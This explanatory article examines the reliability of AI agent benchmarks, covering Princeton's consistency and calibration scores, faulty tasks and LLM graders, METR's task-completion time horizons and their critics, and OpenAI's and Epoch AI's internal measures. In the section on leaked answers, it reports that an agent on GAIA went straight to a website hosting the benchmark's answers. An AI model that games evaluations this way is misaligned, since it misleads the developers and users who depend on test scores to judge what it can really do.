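The scoring method also makes progress in reliability look slow, because overall reliability started at 0.70 and cannot exceed 1. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, reliability closed 62% of the gap to its maximum, while the success rate closed 74% of its own gap, so reliability did lag on these tasks, but only modestly.

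The results on GAIA are more concerning. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 62.8% of its tasks, with a consistency of 0.61 and an overall reliability of 0.79, according to the dashboard's page on the model. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors, but neither was more reliable. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. Some models became more consistent on the hardest questions, apparently because they failed them every time.

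Calibration shows the clearest progress. Claude 3 Haiku's stated confidence was off by an average of 67 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's by 11. Claude models had the best calibration overall, and on GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose stated confidence was consistently too low.

Agents' ability to tell successes from failures has improved less evenly. It rose on the airline benchmark but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0% over both benchmarks, has a discrimination score of 0.54, little better than guessing. The agent with the highest overall reliability is less accurate, at 74.6%, but has a discrimination score of 0.75.

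Even GPT-5.5's good Brier score comes mostly from its success rate. If it had reported 79.5% confidence after every airline task, whatever had happened, it would have scored 0.837 instead of 0.844. GPT-5.2 would have done better with a constant report, scoring 0.76 instead of 0.70. Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether an agent's success rate would rise if it declined the airline tasks it reported the least confidence in. For most models this worked no better than declining tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed modest gains. An airline therefore could not yet rely on such reports to decide which cases a person should review.

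### Objections to the reliability scores

The results rest on two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and 26 airline tasks is a very small sample. A different sample of similar tasks could easily change GPT-5.5's success rate by more than ten points, and a difference of one or two inconsistent tasks between models is almost meaningless. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the narrow coverage and plan to test scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. The large differences between scaffolds in ShellBench suggest that using other scaffolds could change the results considerably.

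The weights in the overall score are also a choice. Without the Brier score, the average of consistency and robustness would be 0.86 for both Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2, although Claude 3 Haiku fails four tasks in five and GPT-5.2 succeeds on most. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight the dimensions to suit their purpose and should look at the individual measures. That advice is sensible, and it implies that the overall score is a poor basis for choosing an agent.

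Variation between runs can be harmless or even useful. An agent that finds a new route when a website is down is better than one that repeats a fixed sequence, and a brainstorming tool is more useful when its ideas vary. In such cases, the researchers suggest leaving out measures of path consistency or using them only for diagnosis. An auditor who has to explain each decision may still want the agent to take the same path every time.

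An agent that is always right is also always consistent, so a more basic objection is that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but call it irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect and developers keep designing harder benchmarks. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with an average success rate of 80% over many runs can score as low as 0.36, but the minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The best agents in the study succeed about 80% of the time, and at that level two equally accurate agents can still differ greatly in consistency. Accuracy on the original wording also doesn't guarantee accuracy on a paraphrase.

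Reliability engineers might object to this use of the term "reliability", which in their field means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a clear definition of failure, a description of the conditions and documented evidence. That evidence may no longer hold after someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. Rabanser and colleagues agree that their scores do not measure reliability in this sense, but reply that nobody can yet list the situations an open-ended agent will meet, and that measurement has to begin before the theory is complete. An airline is in a better position because it has records of what its customers ask for. It could define a wrong charge as a failure, test the agent on a sample of real requests and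 repeat the test after every update.

### Faulty tasks, leaked answers and mistaken graders

A benchmark can also score runs incorrectly. In a 2025 audit, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous requests, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. With its "xhigh" reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 51.6% of runs on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 that were kept. Those figures imply a success rate of 34% on the faulty tasks.

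Errors of this kind affect some measures more than others. An agent that solves a task correctly five times but is marked wrong each time because of a faulty answer key looks perfectly consistent and badly overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks raised GPT-5.2's calibration from 0.68 to 0.81 and improved predictability for almost all agents, but did not reliably improve consistency. Part of the overconfidence that earlier studies found in agents may have come from faulty benchmark tasks.

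Leaked answers distort the results in the other direction. While checking their own scaffold for GAIA, the Princeton researchers found that a folder open to the agent contained a file with the correct answer. File paths revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. An agent that looks up an answer may appear accurate and consistent without being able to do the task. The same check found that a missing software component made the agent fail every task with an Excel file, so these failures were consistent but not caused by the model. Princeton University reports that the team has fixed all these faults.

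The team also corrected its formula for outcome consistency. The preprint's formula overestimated how much results varied between runs, so any task with mixed results scored 0, whether the agent had succeeded in two of five runs or four of five. Four readers independently pointed out the error. Consistency scores from before the correction are therefore too low and can't be compared with current ones.

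When the output is free text, the grader is usually another language model, which makes mistakes. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol grades 90 of the 100 tasks, even though it is also one of the models being tested. Koc and colleagues had people grade 290 of the same decisions without seeing the model's verdicts, and the human graders reached a clear verdict on 278. Among those, they agreed with 186 of the model's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so about one in five of its fails was wrong.

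Grader errors build up just as an agent's own errors do, because a task passes only if every criterion does. Suppose an agent always does a task perfectly, but the grader wrongly fails each of eight criteria 2% of the time. The agent would pass 85% of single attempts, and would pass all three of three attempts only 62% of the time. It would look erratic even though the grader caused every failure.

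Strict criteria can also shift what a score measures. In one ShellBench task, the user asks for a restaurant that suits everyone's budget, diet and schedule, along with the files behind the decision. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts (26%) passed, and 518 failed solely because the agents did not name all the required files. The criterion is legitimate because the user asked for the files, but the pass rate mostly reflects how well agents cite their sources. A user who needed only the restaurant would have received a correct answer 98% of the time.

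Safety scores also need careful interpretation, because Koc and colleagues count how often agents break safety criteria but do not measure how much harm would follow. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion. Some of these failures are serious, such as recommending a duplicate payment, but others are omissions. In 646 of 846 attempts at one task, the agent did not ensure that someone would pick up a child from school, and it could fail that criterion just by not mentioning the pickup.

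Faulty tasks and graders matter more as agents improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks have a wrong answer key, a perfect agent scores 95% at best, and benchmark errors cause most of a very good agent's recorded failures. A developer needs a benchmark with errors in far fewer than 1% of its tasks to distinguish an agent that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 99.9%.

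## Measuring how long a task agents can finish

A pass rate depends on how hard a benchmark's tasks are, so 60% on one benchmark may be a better result than 80% on another. METR's time horizons are meant to avoid this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

### From human times to a horizon

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has four steps:

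1. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If METR has no reliable times, an expert estimates the length.
2. An agent attempts every task six times, and a program scores each attempt. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
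3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures imply a β of about 0.82. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 27% chance of finishing an eight-hour one. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

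### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

An agent's time horizon does not predict its result on any particular task. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs on a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, while a curve that treats runs as independent predicts about 60%. An agent's failures near its horizon therefore depend more on the task than on luck,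 so trying again often won't help.

The human times also come from people who are new to the task, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would usually be faster. A task also counts as long only if people cannot simply divide up the work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Horizons differ between kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because of poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's main task suite contains no customer service tasks, so an airline cannot use a model's horizon to predict how well the model will change flights.

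### Three versions

METR has published three main versions of the measurement. The table shows the doubling time of the 50% horizon in each.

| Version | Tasks | Doubling time | Longest 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 7 months, since 2019 | About 1 hour |
| January 2026 | 228 | 4.3 months, since 2023 | 5 h 20 min |
| November 2026 | Adds longer and more open-ended tasks | 3.6 months | Up to 27 hours |

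At the latest rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the original rate. But part of the change between versions comes from the new tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January version, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes although the model had not changed, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Lower figures for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

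The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. With the same January data, it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two, so it is not clear evidence that progress has sped up further.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) obtained the 27-hour figure for METR using new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

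### Higher success rates

A person deciding whether to hand over a task will usually want better than even odds of success, and the 80% horizon can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours if its curve were as steep as GPT-5's, or about two and a half hours if it were as shallow as Opus 4.6's. These two estimates are rough conversions, not measurements.

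METR's January note describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought". The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, and a few surprising failures on easy tasks affect both horizons. METR (2026) demonstrated this in March by changing Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This change lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, because the best-fitting curve was steeper without the easy failures. Brittleness on easy tasks can therefore lengthen an agent's 50% horizon, which is a good reason to look at both horizons.

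METR does not report 99% horizons. In its January note, it estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Tasks that need judgment

Most tasks in METR's earlier suites have an answer that a program can check. But it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may never agree. An agent working on such a problem cannot run a test, read the error and try again. It is also harder to train models for this work, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt.

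The November update included some of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans it tested. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

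The failure to design a useful evaluation is striking, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many human proposals would have passed. Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Rabanser on the reliability scores, told MIT Technology Review that the result was unsurprising and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

METR's tests of individual models give some idea of what goes wrong. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) later found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

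### How far the figures can be trusted

METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to use. The time horizon therefore reflects agents' performance on clean tasks better than on ordinary work, as METR acknowledges.

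Human times are also a source of error. METR estimated in March that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are the most likely to be too long, because extreme values in noisy data are often extreme partly by chance. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although METR could not rule out reductions anywhere from zero to 60%.

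ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had already acknowledged that counting these attempts would raise its estimates of task length, but it leaves them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

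The trend is more secure than the level. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice too long, but the time between doublings would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which could cause such an error.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did.

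This is a good correction, but it mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled result almost matched METR's chart. They warn that longer tasks could contain another flat or steep stretch, so a jump from 27 to 54 hours may not reflect the same gain in ability as a jump from 5 to 10 hours.

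*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of trend to METR's January data. All four fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The post also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. METR found a much smaller error in its March analysis, where reasonable alternative curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%.

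METR's main reply to such criticism is that it never meant the horizons to be precise. In January, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on its original tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The note's author, who was also one of the original study's main authors, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and considers the long-run rate of growth the important result. That is a fair defence of the chart as a record of progress, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular five-hour job.

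### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers how the company's own researchers use coding agents in their work. The agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In March, they had finished 23% without help.

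Agents' average success rate depends on which tasks researchers delegate to them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. If an equal mix of these two types shifted to 70% checks, the average would rise from 52% to about 63% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents get better, which could lower the average despite the improvement.

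Two months earlier, the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are compatible, because an agent can complete a three-day task and still fail half of the three-hour ones.

METR's curve predicts a higher success rate. If the curve is as steep as GPT-5's, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 86% of three-hour tasks. The agents at OpenAI may have had shorter horizons than the best public model, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

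Naam (2026) makes the strongest version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of 1 September, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure must therefore be about 12 minutes.

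Much of that ratio comes from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a general benchmark index into horizons. METR itself found a horizon of up to 27 hours in November, but at 50% success. With the rough estimate above of two and a half to five hours at 80% success, the ratio falls to between about 12 and 25, which is still too large to ignore.

Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew little between June and October. The 50% horizon seems to have grown faster. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, a rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length corresponds to a horizon about 3.6 times as long. Over seven or eight months, that is a doubling roughly every four months, close to METR's rate. Agents at OpenAI may be completing longer tasks at the expected pace while still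 failing some short ones.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and had people grade the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

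The 17-point difference suggests that benchmarks can miss something an employer would notice. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings, a weakness METR also saw in Mythos 5. The one partial exception to the poor results was that two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

The standard is demanding, and one organisation's tasks are a small part of all office work. A report that scores 82% may still save the user hours of work. But if every report has a flaw that an employee would have avoided, someone has to read each one closely enough to find it.

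### Where the gap could come from

Some of the gap between models' performance on benchmarks and on real work probably comes from the choice of tasks. METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, and it needs results that a program can score. Developers train models on similar problems. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

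Missing context also matters. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a task that takes one of them three hours might take METR's contractors nine. On the curve used above, this would lower the expected success rate from 86% to 71%. The researchers would have to be about eleven times as fast as the contractors to lower it to 46%, so context could explain a good part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The agent may also lack facts that nobody wrote down, such as why a colleague abandoned an earlier approach.

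Standards also differ. A benchmark usually accepts any program that passes its tests, while a researcher may also want code that others can maintain. If Epoch's standard were the pass mark, all six models would have a success rate of zero on its tasks, even though Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

Brittleness could explain why the 80% horizon is so short. If agents at OpenAI complete nearly half of their three-hour tasks but succeed less than 80% of the time on tasks longer than 12 minutes, their success rate declines slowly with task length, and many failures must occur on tasks that a person could do quickly. Naam discusses the objection that impossible tasks would have the same effect. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible as written, no agent could exceed 80% at any length.

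An overall success rate cannot separate these causes, but a fairly simple experiment could. A company could give a sample of the agent's failed tasks to a skilled newcomer, with the same written instructions. Any task the newcomer also fails is probably impossible or lacks context. The company could then run the agent several more times on the remaining tasks and have the same person judge all the results. Mixed results on a task would suggest that the agent is erratic, while repeated failure would suggest that it cannot yet do the task.
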